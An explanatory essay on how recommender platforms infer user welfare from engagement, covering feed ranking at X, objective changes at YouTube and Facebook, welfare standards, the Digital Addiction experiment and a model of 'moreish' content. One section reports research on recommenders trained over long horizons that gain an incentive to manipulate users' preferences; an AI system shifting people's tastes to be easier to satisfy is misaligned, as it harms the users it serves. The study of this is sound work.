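# Designing a platform to serve its users' welfare when it can observe only their behaviour

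## The problem of a well-meaning platform that sees only behaviour

Online platforms such as YouTube, Instagram and X hold far more material than anyone could look through, so their software has to pick what each user sees. The companies record in great detail what users click, how long they watch and whether they reply, but have very little record of how much users benefit. A platform that wanted to benefit its users would have to infer the benefit from their behaviour, and that inference can be wrong even when nobody is trying to exploit anyone.

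*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022; published in *Management Science* in 2024) compares such a platform to a party host whose guest has quickly eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps and want more, or may hope that somebody will move the bowl out of reach but keep eating while it is there. The host sees the same nearly empty bowl either way, so refilling it on the assumption that the guest wants more may make things worse. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been harmless. Banning crisps from the party would be excessive, since they are much less harmful than cigarettes. Guests also differ in how strongly a dish of nuts tempts them.

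The comparison makes the platform look better than it is in two ways. A restaurant knows the nutritional content of what it serves, whereas a platform has no such figure for a video or a post. And no host can engineer a crisp to make one particular guest eat as many as possible, but a platform comes close to this when it selects from a vast supply of content for each user, with consumption as its guide.

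### How a feed decides what to show

The software that does the picking is a recommender system. X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported, and released an update in May. The accompanying description by X (2026) gives the steps. When a user opens the feed, the system loads that user's recent history and gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the network. It discards duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. A neural network adapted from Grok, a language model made by the AI company xAI, then estimates how likely this user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. Liking, replying, reposting, clicking and lingering are on the list, and so are muting the author and reporting the post. The system combines the estimates into one number:

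score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. After some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the screen, the system shows the posts with the highest scores.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the weights affect the ranking. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A holiday photograph has a predicted probability of 0.10 for a like, 0.01 for a reply and 0 for a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. For a provocative political claim the probabilities are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.001, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24 and ranks above the photograph. If the platform's staff decide that a reply is worth only 5, the scores become 0.15 for the photograph and 0.09 for the claim, which reverses the order even though the predictions are the same.

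X's description does not give the values of its weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute observed that the ranking formula Twitter released in 2023 weighted predicted negative feedback heavily, and that platforms tend to adjust such weights often.

Companies usually judge an adjustment with an A/B experiment. They randomly assign users to the old version or the new one, wait, and compare the averages of the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the change. But the experiment can't determine which average the company should compare, and the readily available ones measure behaviour, such as session length and clicks. The company therefore uses behaviour both as what the network predicts and as the measure of whether the new ranking is better.

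### From use to benefit

Engagement here means measured use: clicks, replies, watch time and session length. User welfare means how much good the platform does a user, judged by the user's own considered, long-run preferences unless stated otherwise. A platform can't measure welfare directly, so if it cares about welfare it has to optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The justification for using engagement as the proxy is the revealed-preference assumption that people choose what is best for them, so their choices show what they want.

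Kleinberg and colleagues regard this assumption as ubiquitous in how platforms model users, and the companies' own explanations support that view. In a post from about 2021 on its recommender, YouTube justified using clicks by saying that "you wouldn't click on something you don't want to watch". X reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system and that the network learns what is relevant to a user from what that user liked, replied to and shared.

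People who build these systems have understandable reasons to rely on the assumption. Behavioural data arrive constantly, for nearly every item anyone sees, with no effort from the user. YouTube put its own intake at more than 80 billion signals a day. Direct evidence of welfare is scarcer. A company can ask people whether a video was worth their time, but most viewers of most videos never answer. The assumption also lets the company avoid deciding what is good for its users, which many of them would resent.

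This is roughly true for plenty of content. In the simplest version of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, if impulse played no part and people stayed only as long as they judged it worthwhile, longer sessions would mean happier users. A platform could then make users happier by maximising session length. This approach fails when people carry on with things they would, on reflection, rather stop.

### Bad incentives and bad inference

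The complaint that platforms serve their users badly has some experimental support. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. The participants did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. If many people use social media heavily but would lose little without it, something has gone wrong, and there are two quite different explanations for it.

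One explanation is that the incentives are bad. A firm can make money by creating something that benefits both itself and its users, or by extracting value from its users, for instance by showing them whatever sells the most advertising. This explanation is clearly persuasive. In October 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, credited its AI spending with stronger engagement and "substantial incremental advertising revenue", according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. Its results for the same quarter included a $9.89 billion charge for an agreement with 52 attorneys general. Meta (2026) says the agreement resolves litigation over teen mental health and social media, with payments of up to about $18.59 billion.

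On the other account, the problem is a bad inference. The platform means well, like the host who has nothing to gain from the crisps, but it takes heavy use as a sign of benefit and so serves more of whatever people use heavily.

A firm that wants advertising revenue and a firm that believes watching means enjoyment will both try to lengthen sessions, so it is hard to tell whether a real company is acting from greed or from a mistaken model of its users. Kleinberg and colleagues separate the two by assuming an altruistic platform, one that wants only its users' welfare, and asking what it would do with the data that platforms have. Anything that still goes wrong must come from the platform's model of the user.

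This assumption is not a claim about Meta or anybody else, though it may seem naive given the sums just mentioned. The paper treats the exercise as essential even for a reader who mostly blames profit, because profit-seeking does its damage through users' psychology, and regulators need to understand that psychology to say which practices are harmful. The cause also affects which remedies would work. A subscription model or a non-profit owner should solve the problem if incentives are its only cause, but if part of the problem is inferring welfare from behaviour, a new owner with the same data would still face that part.

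A third party that earns nothing from the platform might write a browser plugin to re-order a user's feed for the user's benefit. The plugin would have no advertisers or growth targets, but it could observe only what the user clicked and how long they stayed. Without further information, it would have to put the more engaging items first, as the platform did.

That argument depends heavily on the condition "without further information". A platform, like a plugin, can ask its users what they want. The two accounts are again hard to separate here, because a company that earns more from longer sessions has little reason to pay for evidence that the sessions do no good. Assuming the platform is altruistic removes that reluctance, so any difficulty that remains will face every operator, whatever its business model.

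### Two changes of objective

YouTube and Facebook have both announced that an earlier measure had served users poorly and that they were replacing it.

YouTube's recommendations at first favoured videos that drew clicks. In 2012 YouTube explained, in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, that this had rewarded videos that attracted viewers but failed to keep them. The new system would suggest videos according to how much they added to a person's total viewing time, including time spent on the videos that followed. Creators who trimmed their videos to raise the share that people finished, or padded them to collect more minutes, had misunderstood the target, which was the length of the whole viewing session. YouTube inferred viewers' happiness from their behaviour, reasoning that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". The post added that more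 watching brought more opportunities for revenue.

YouTube later said that views fell by 20 per cent immediately after the change. Business Insider reported that its engineer Cristos Goodrow recalled a moment of panic, which passed when the figures showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. He called viewers' continued watching "a better estimate of the value they were getting", which it probably was. In YouTube's example, a tennis fan who wants to see a Wimbledon match clicks on several videos of people in their bedrooms talking about it before finding one that shows the match. Counting clicks makes all these videos look like successes, while measuring watch time picks out the one that showed the match.

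Yet replacing clicks with watch time worked because the problem with clicks was visible in behaviour, as viewers quickly left. Watch time has a problem that behaviour does not reveal, because someone who stays up too late watching videos they will regret produces the same record as someone having a very good evening. The YouTube post of about 2021 acknowledges that not all watch time is equal, and its author admits to having sometimes sat up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. By then the company had begun to survey viewers about what they had watched, so it no longer relied on behaviour alone.

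In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told his product teams to stop concentrating on relevant content and to aim for "more meaningful social interactions". He expected time on the site and some measures of engagement to fall in the short term, but thought the business would gain in the long run, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). The company had already accepted one such fall. Facebook (2018) reported that its changes in the last quarter of 2017, which included showing fewer viral videos, had reduced time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. That is less than a minute and a half for each of its more than two billion monthly users, but a company that wanted only to maximise use would not have chosen to give it up.

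In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of Facebook's News Feed, explained how the feed would identify meaningful interactions. It already ranked posts by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. Now it would also predict which posts a user would want to discuss with friends, and raise posts that inspired back-and-forth discussion in the comments. Posts from friends and family would rank above those from publishers and businesses. He named live video, which drew six times as many interactions as ordinary video, as one kind of public content likely to do well.

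The stated goal was now much closer to welfare, but the company was still measuring actions, though different ones. A comment takes more effort than a click and may well be better evidence that a post mattered to someone. But a family quarrel is also a back-and-forth discussion. Mosseri did exclude one kind of false positive, "engagement-bait" that goads people into commenting, which the company was already demoting. Excluding it required a judgement about the posts themselves, because bait could not be identified by counting comments.

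### What the companies say they optimise now

X's published objective is the simplest of the recent ones. It scores each post by a weighted sum of the actions a user is predicted to take, with negative weights on actions such as blocking and reporting. These weights let a user's displeasure lower a post's score, but only when the user acts on it. They do not capture the regret of someone who scrolls for an hour without blocking or reporting anything.

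Meta's position comes mostly from Zuckerberg's testimony in 2026, when the company he heads was facing lawsuits over the harm its products allegedly do to young people. Fortune (2026) reported that, in a deposition for a New Mexico case, he agreed that time spent had been a major engagement goal and said the company had focused on other metrics since some time in 2017. At a trial in Los Angeles in February, opposing counsel produced a 2016 email in which he discussed raising time spent by 12 per cent over three years. He answered, "We changed that," according to Good Morning America (2026). KVIA reported him as saying that Instagram now focused on "utility and value".

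The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, then showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026, a 15 per cent increase and slightly steeper than the goal in the old email. A milestone may be a forecast rather than a target, and Zuckerberg denied that the milestones reflected an effort to maximise scrolling. He said time spent was a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, the Daily Journal reported.

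Zuckerberg's answer amounts to the revealed-preference assumption, and an honest executive would give it as naturally as an evasive one. At the same trial, Lanier raised the weakness in this assumption by asking him whether people tend to use something more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg replied, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), adding that he did not think it applied. If people use a product more when it is valuable and also when it is addictive, then a rise from 40 minutes to 46 is consistent with either, and the company would need other evidence to know which it had brought about.

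## What "user welfare" can mean when people regret what they choose

A company looking for better evidence of welfare than minutes of use would first have to decide what it means to benefit someone. The definition matters mainly when a user's plans, choices and later judgements conflict, and there are several rival views about which of them should count.

### Four standards of welfare

Suppose a woman plans to watch one episode of a detective series and be asleep by eleven, but watches until two in the morning.

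One standard is the preferences of her long-run self. Kleinberg and colleagues split a person into system 1, which reacts impulsively to the next item, and system 2, which looks ahead. They choose to treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones and system 1's as an obstacle to them, though they accept that one could instead say the person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. By this standard, the platform should have helped her stop at eleven.

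Experienced well-being is how her life feels as she lives it, so the misery of the following morning is subtracted from the pleasure of the evening. A fair calculation also includes what she would have done instead of watching the series. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) defines a simulated traveller's welfare as the experienced benefit of an outing minus the cost of getting there. It also measures regret, defined as the shortfall from the best outing available. A restaurant across town can be worth the drive and still produce regret by this measure if the café round the corner would have been better.

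Under reflective endorsement, the evening served her welfare if she would approve of it after thinking it over, knowing how it went and what else she could have done. This hypothetical judgement can override her long-run preference, which was the plan she actually made before she knew how good the series was.

In 2009 the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a standard that needs neither selves nor feelings, in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They separate the options on offer from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation such as the time of choosing or the default setting, which may sway the choice but have no bearing on which option is better. Their central definition is strict:

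x is better than y for a person if, under every condition, the person never chooses y when x is available.

If the woman picks sleep over the series when she decides at breakfast, and the series over sleep when she decides at midnight, neither is better by this definition. The series may still rank above a quiz show that she would never pick over it. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard choices that rest on a demonstrable mistake, such as misreading the options, which can produce a ranking where there was none. This choice-based definition of welfare keeps the revealed-preference assumption only where choices don't conflict.

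### An enjoyed binge and an unwatched film

Now suppose the woman loved the series and wakes up tired but without regrets. The extra hours were a failure by the standard of her plan, but she endorses them, and they probably added to her experienced well-being too, unless the next day was dreadful. We can't judge the extra hours by choice-based welfare, because her choices at breakfast and at midnight conflict.

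This is awkward for the long-run standard, since nobody, including the woman, now thinks anything went wrong. A defender could say that her true long-run preference is the one she holds the morning after, but that makes the standard hard to distinguish from reflective endorsement, and people may come to accept almost anything they have done. It seems better to put some weight on the word "considered". A bedtime she picked without much thought should count for less than one she would still pick after a dozen such nights.

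In the opposite case, somebody saves a worthy documentary and never watches it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, recount how one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as a first disc when Netflix still posted DVDs, and returned it unwatched four months later. They also cite a study by Milkman and colleagues of an online rental service, Quickflix, where the films customers queued and the order in which they watched them suggested different preferences.

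By the long-run standard, the film was the right thing to send, but sending it did no good. Experienced well-being might favour the sitcom that the subscriber presumably watched instead. On reflection, the subscriber might decide that the order reflected a wish to be someone who watches *Lawrence of Arabia*, and give up that wish. Choice-based welfare again gives no ranking, because the subscriber chose the film when ordering for later but passed it over every evening afterwards.

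The author did eventually watch it, on a 15-hour flight. So the original wish was real, but the author acted on it only when there was little else to do. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a recommender should aim for the benefit people get from what they consume, which may be quite different from the benefit of what it recommends. They call this benefit "enrichment" and deliberately leave open whether it consists of stated preferences, long-term benefit or something else. That is reasonable in a mathematical model, but a company collecting data soon has to choose between asking "did you enjoy this?" and "are you glad you spent the time?", which are different questions.

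### When the feed has changed the taste

So far, the user's tastes have stayed fixed while the choices varied. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell considered a harder case, where tastes change because what a recommender shows people influences what they come to like. They argued that a system trained to do well over a long period has an incentive to make its users' preferences easier to satisfy.

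An example with invented numbers shows where the incentive comes from. A man gets 6 units of satisfaction from a week of hiking films and 2 from a week of angry political clips. After two weeks of the clips his tastes change, and he now gets 8 from a week of clips and would get 3 from hiking films. If each week is scored by his tastes at the time, ten weeks of hiking films yield 60 units and ten weeks of clips yield 2 × 2 + 8 × 8 = 68, so a system that maximises this total will show him the clips and change his tastes. Scored by his original tastes throughout, the clips yield only 20 units and the hiking films 60. Scored by his new tastes, the clips yield 80 and the hiking films 30.

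The long-run standard doesn't settle this, because the man's long-run self after the change differs from the one before it. He would endorse whichever feed he ended up with. If the units stand for how good he feels, experienced well-being favours changing him. Choice-based welfare gives no ranking unless the analyst discards the later choices as products of manipulation, and the choices alone don't show that they are.

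Carroll and his co-authors proposed that designers use past interactions to learn how preferences change, and so estimate such shifts before releasing a system. Designers would then penalise a recommender for taking users outside a range of "safe shifts", for instance the changes they would have undergone without the system. In simulations this prevented the manipulation while still producing engagement. But somebody has to decide which shifts count as safe. Friends and teachers change people's tastes too, often for the better, and a platform that held everyone to the tastes they arrived with would never help anyone discover a new kind of music.

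*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) compares eight ways of defining a system's goal when the system can influence the preferences it is supposed to serve. Each either permits influence that people would not want or is too averse to risk, and the paper concludes that there may be no straightforward solution. A platform can still treat a large shift in its users' preferences as a warning, but once it has helped shape those preferences, it can't use them to settle what its goal should be.

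### The argument for the long-run self

If the platform has not shaped the tastes in question, a decent argument with four premises supports siding with the user's long-run self.

1. What people pick in the moment sometimes conflicts with what they want when they look ahead.
2. A platform cannot be neutral in this conflict, because any way of ordering a feed makes one side more likely to win.
3. The forward-looking preference takes in more of what the person cares about, such as sleep, work and other ways to spend the evening, while the impulse responds mainly to the next item.
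4. People who notice the conflict tend to take the forward-looking side themselves. They hide the biscuits from their impulsive selves, and rarely try to stop themselves from planning.

If all this is true, a platform that wants to benefit its users should go by the forward-looking preference wherever the two conflict.

The second premise is hard to dispute for anything that ranks content. The first and fourth are empirical. The third is the weakest, because someone who plans on Sunday to watch documentaries all week doesn't feel how tired they will be on Thursday. They know more about how Thursday's choice will affect the next day, but may know less about the evening itself. So I expect a sensible platform to treat the long-run preference as a default that good evidence about a particular evening could override.

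*Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), applies the same standard to the features of an app. It calls a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment. A merely engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more use in future. Both kinds increase the time people spend, and the brief describes telling them apart as a key challenge that needs more research.

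### The objection to an inner rational agent

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that behavioural welfare economics mistakenly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices. The economist tries to "purify" these choices by working out what the agent would have chosen without the distortion. Infante and his co-authors objected that nobody had shown that such an agent exists, or explained what kind of reasoning would give it coherent preferences.

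One example in the literature is a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. Even with complete information, unlimited reasoning power and perfect self-control, he might still want the cake more when he sees it at the front. He has made no error of logic or fact to correct, and there may be no hidden truth about which he "really" prefers. The same could hold for someone who wants to watch a series more after hearing its theme tune.

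This seems right about many small choices, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to find a complete ranking of content in each user's head. But a platform can work with much less. Someone who repeatedly tries to stop at eleven, fails and complains about it has told the platform that they want to stop, and it can act on that without assuming they have settled preferences about anything else. Choice-based welfare also allows the ranking to be incomplete where the customer's choices don't settle which option is better.

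Sugden's alternative is to judge arrangements by the opportunities they offer rather than by whether people get what they prefer. This supports giving users a choice of feeds. It helps less with deciding what goes at the top of a feed, because users already have the opportunity to see almost everything but will see very little of it.

The modest reply depends on people really taking sides against their own behaviour, and doing so when it costs them something.

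### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this on American adults between March and July 2020 in *Digital Addiction* (2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022). They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not hint at the study's subject. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The analysis covers the 1,933 people who completed the study and their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day on these apps.

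When asked about their phone use over the previous three weeks, 42 per cent of participants said it was about right and 0.5 per cent said it was too little. The rest said it was too much, and on average they would ideally have cut it by 34 per cent. People may say they use their phones too much because it sounds respectable, so the experimenters also gave participants chances to act on their answers.

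A random 60 per cent could set daily time limits for each app, with any change taking effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed, and most of them could not reopen it immediately. Nobody paid them to use the feature, but 89 per cent at some point set limits tight enough to restrict their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, compared with the control group. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People whose choices in the moment matched their wishes would seem to have little reason to pay for a feature that mainly takes options away.

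Separately, the experimenters chose a quarter of participants at random and paid them $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. It stayed 19 minutes a day lower for the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower for the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit formation, meaning that using less now makes people want less later.

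People also slightly underestimated their future use. The control group repeatedly predicted about 6 minutes a day less than they went on to use, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent average.

The same experiment's results are much less dramatic when judged by experienced well-being. The payments raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants reported concentrating better, but their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. The limits also shifted about 12 minutes a day to other apps on the phone, roughly half the time they saved. A platform that judged welfare by what people want in advance would conclude that many of its users need help to stop, but it would find rather little to improve if it judged by how they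 feel.

### What the 31 per cent estimate assumes

The paper's main estimate is that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. This figure comes from a model, and no treatment measured it directly. In the model, people at the moment of use act as if each hour were worth γ dollars more than they would have thought beforehand. Allcott and colleagues call γ "temptation" and calculate its size from two of the treatment effects they measured.

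- Price response: a payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so the value of the marginal hour changes by 2.50 ÷ (56/60) ≈ $2.68 for each extra hour of daily use.
- Temptation: in their first three weeks the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, so γ ≈ 2.68 × (24.3/60) ≈ $1.09 an hour.

A tax of $1.09 an hour would then bring people's use down to what they would have chosen in advance. Habit adds to the effect of temptation. Allcott and colleagues estimate, from how the effect of the payments faded, that an extra minute a day during one three-week period adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next period and 0.10 in the one after. When use stays high, these additions build on one another and in the long run roughly double the effect of temptation, from 24 minutes a day to 48, which is 31 per cent of 153 minutes.

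The calculation assumes that demand is linear, that habits decay at a constant rate, and that the limits removed all temptation. If the limits removed only some temptation, the true figure would be higher. Allcott and colleagues also estimated larger effects under most of the alternative assumptions they tried, and when they reweighted the sample to resemble American adults.

The claim that habit doubles the effect is more doubtful. If habit works as the model requires, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as people lost the habit, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that motivation may have faded, or that habits respond differently to payments and to self-imposed limits. The fall measured in the experiment was 16 per cent, so about half of the 31 per cent is extrapolated.

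Other features of the study could have shifted the result in either direction. The participants were volunteers, and the pandemic had just begun. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, which probably made the limits more effective than an unadvertised setting would be. Short videos have become far more common since 2020.

The model also assumes the long-run standard. It treats any use beyond what people would have chosen in advance as a self-control problem, including the woman's late night with the detective series, however glad she is that she stayed up.

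Even if a large share of their use is unwanted, people may still be better off with social media than without it. They didn't value most of the hours they regret much either way. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year for all American users. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms provide Americans with between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of benefit a year.

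These sums leave out the effects that users have on one another. Bursztyn and colleagues found that users gain from social media when each is considered alone, but that the total is negative after counting the harm to people who stay off it. Some users would prefer that the platform didn't exist but stay on it because everyone else is there. Their use can be entirely deliberate, so a platform would still miss the problem if it served each user's considered preference while taking everyone else's use as given.

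### Addiction or habit

Later critics have objected more to the word "addiction" than to these estimates. Allcott and colleagues use it as economists do, to mean habit formation combined with self-control problems, which is a much looser definition than the one clinicians use.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,000 Americans that found heavy use is usually a habit. Ahene's *Most Instagram Users Overestimate Their Addiction to Social Media, Study Finds* reports that the researchers, Anderson and Wood, judged 2 per cent of users to be at risk of addiction based on clinical symptoms, and thought media talk of addiction might have inflated even that figure. Gunschera (2026) looked for signs of addiction in two preregistered experiments that measured wanting by how much effort people would make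 for a reward. One compared TikTok with Netflix among 95 people, and the other compared ordinary with devalued TikTok rewards among 235 people grouped by how addicted they said they were. Wanting did not differ between the conditions or the groups.

Wadsley, a researcher quoted in Nautilus' *Social Media Is Not Heroin*, reports that most people can cut their social media use substantially without severe effects on mood or cravings. The students in the study spent much of the time they saved on video games and online shopping.

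The finding that people gave up 22 minutes a day when they could set limits still holds, but all this suggests that in many cases they had no powerful craving to overcome. Someone who opens Instagram at every bus stop out of habit may have no strong desire for it, and their behaviour is then even weaker evidence of what they want than if they had given in to temptation. This also means a platform should not take users' word for it when they call themselves addicts.

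### The charge of paternalism

A company that claims to have a better measure of what its users want than their clicks gives itself permission to manage how they spend their free time. Users then have no protection if the company misreads them. This is true even though the usual defence makes two fair points, that the company is applying the user's own standard rather than imposing its values, and that it has to rank the content somehow.

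The danger is greatest when a platform applies the average to everyone. In the experiment, 42 per cent of participants were content with their phone use. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of people (26 per cent in the original paper) and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A feed designed to cut everyone's use by the average 48 minutes would deprive many satisfied people of something they like and fall well short for the heaviest users.

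Allcott and colleagues therefore prefer tools that let people select the help they need. Their results give this some support. The payments and limits improved survey outcomes two to three times as much for people who had said beforehand that they wanted to restrict their use, or who scored high on addiction, as for others. Such tools help people less if they underestimate their problem, as many in the experiment did.

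They may not work for teenagers at all. The experiment included nobody under 18. Allcott and colleagues suggest that teenagers may not yet have a settled view of how much use would suit them in the long run, and so may have little wish to limit it. If a child has no considered preference to defer to, paternalism is unavoidable, because a parent, a legislator or the company has to judge what is good for the child.

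## A model in which longer use can mean less benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues model the conflict between the impulsive system 1 and the forward-looking system 2 within a single session. The platform observes only engagement, which here means the number of items the user consumes in that session. A few lines of algebra are enough to determine when a longer session leaves the user better or worse off.

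### Two selves and one feed

A user opens an app and meets a stream of posts or videos, one after another. System 2 wants some of this content but not an unlimited amount. Four quantities describe the situation:

- Value (v) is the average benefit of an item to system 2 while it still wants content.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item makes system 1 continue automatically to the next one.
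- The outside option (W) is what the user would gain by spending the time of one item elsewhere.

System 1 is quicker than system 2. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app. In both decisions, it accounts for the items the user may later sit through because of system 1.

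At some point, further items stop benefiting system 2. A woman who opened the app to catch up with her friends' news, for example, gains nothing from more items once she has caught up, though each still takes time. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that this point comes with probability 1 − q after each item, regardless of how many came before. They show that this is equivalent to giving the user an appetite of unknown size, which each item partly satisfies. An hour-long lecture presumably satisfies more of it than a ten-second clip, and so has a lower span.

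### The length and the benefit of a session

A session has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts until system 2 has had enough. The user consumes one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected length of this part is

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

If q = 0.8, that comes to 5 items. System 1 doesn't affect the wanted part, since system 2 would have stayed anyway. System 2 is just as likely to have had enough after the tenth item as after the first, so a session worth starting stays worth continuing until system 2 has had enough.

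The unwanted part begins when system 2 would like to leave. If the last wanted item did not appeal to system 1, the user leaves at once. But with probability p it did, and the user consumes at least one unwanted item. The probability of at least two is p², and so on, which gives an expected length of p + p² + … = p/(1 − p). Adding the two parts together:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

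Each wanted item brings the user v and costs W, because the user gives up the outside option to consume it. Each unwanted item brings nothing and still costs W. So:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If this is negative, system 2 foresees the loss and does not open the app, so length and utility are both zero. Rearranging the formula shows that utility equals the total benefit of the wanted items, v/(1 − q), minus W times the length of the whole session.

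Suppose W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8. The user wants 5 items on average and gets 15 units of benefit from them. The table shows what happens as the platform raises only moreishness.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.909) | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| above 10/11 | user stays away | 0 | 0 |

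In the first four rows, the user gets the same 15 units from the content, and only the time they spend changes. By 15 items, they could have gained just as much by doing something else. Most of the harm comes when p is already high. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.909 adds one unwanted item, as many as raising it from 0 to 0.5.

### Why the user quits suddenly

Each small increase in moreishness lengthens a user's sessions, until the user stops coming altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. As long as the user still gains something from visiting, the platform can make the content slightly more moreish and lengthen the session without losing them. An altruistic platform that chose the level of moreishness to maximise engagement would therefore eliminate the user's benefit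 by mistake.

The paper describes such a user as going "cold turkey", and observes that people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. In the model, use is heaviest just before the user quits, so heavy use needn't be a sign of enjoyment. The model can also explain why someone would avoid an app for weeks and then spend a whole evening on it, since expecting to lose the evening is a good reason to stay away. Someone else may stay away because the content isn't worth the time (v is below W).

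In the model, users keep visiting as long as the wanted share of the session is at least W/v. With v = 3 and W = 1, they put up with a session that is up to two-thirds unwanted. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. If that were the unwanted share, a typical user would be far from quitting, with a session of about 7.2 items and a utility of 7.8. But if v were only 1.45, the same share would bring the user to the point of leaving. The comparison is rough, because the 31 per cent includes the effect of habit, which the model leaves out. Still, it shows that how much people gain overall depends on both the amount of unwanted use and how much better the wanted content is than whatever else they could be doing.

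Real users would not all quit at once, because their outside options differ. At p = 0.9, a user with W = 1.1 would have a utility of −0.4 and has already left, while a user with W = 0.9 still gains 2.4. Users with better outside options leave first, so a platform may see a gradual decline even though each user in the model quits abruptly. Individuals may also leave gradually. In the model used by *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), good recommendations make a user interact more often and poor ones less often, so a disappointed user drifts away over many interactions.

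### When moreish content is also better

So far, moreishness has only done harm. But what appeals to impulse is often enjoyable on reflection too, such as a well-told story that makes people want the next instalment. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + p, and keep W = 1 and q = 0.8. Utility becomes

5(2 + p) − p/(1 − p)

At first, raising p helps the user, because it makes each of the five wanted items better while adding very little unwanted time. The better items always raise utility by 5 units per unit of p, but the extra unwanted time lowers it by 1/(1 − p)² per unit of p, which grows quickly. The two effects are equal at p ≈ 0.55, where utility peaks at about 11.5 and the session lasts about 6.2 items. Engagement keeps rising until p ≈ 0.94, where the session lasts about 19.7 items and utility is zero, and the user quits if p goes any higher.

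| Moreishness (p) | Value (v) | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.55 | 3.55 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.90 | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.94 | 3.94 | 19.7 | 0 |

A platform that refused to show anything moreish would leave the user with 10 units when 11.5 were available. This formalises the argument against banning crisps from the party. A platform that maximised engagement would eventually do far worse, but its early tests would lengthen sessions and make users happier, so its staff might reasonably conclude that engagement was a good guide.

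The feed with v = 3.94 also has the best individual videos, yet users gain nothing from a session on it because they watch too much. Someone who judged the feeds by sampling a few videos and rating each one would prefer this feed to all the others.

If value rises by α for each unit of p, a little moreishness benefits the user only when α is greater than W(1 − q), which is 0.2 in this example. When α is below that threshold, the best level of moreishness for the user is zero.

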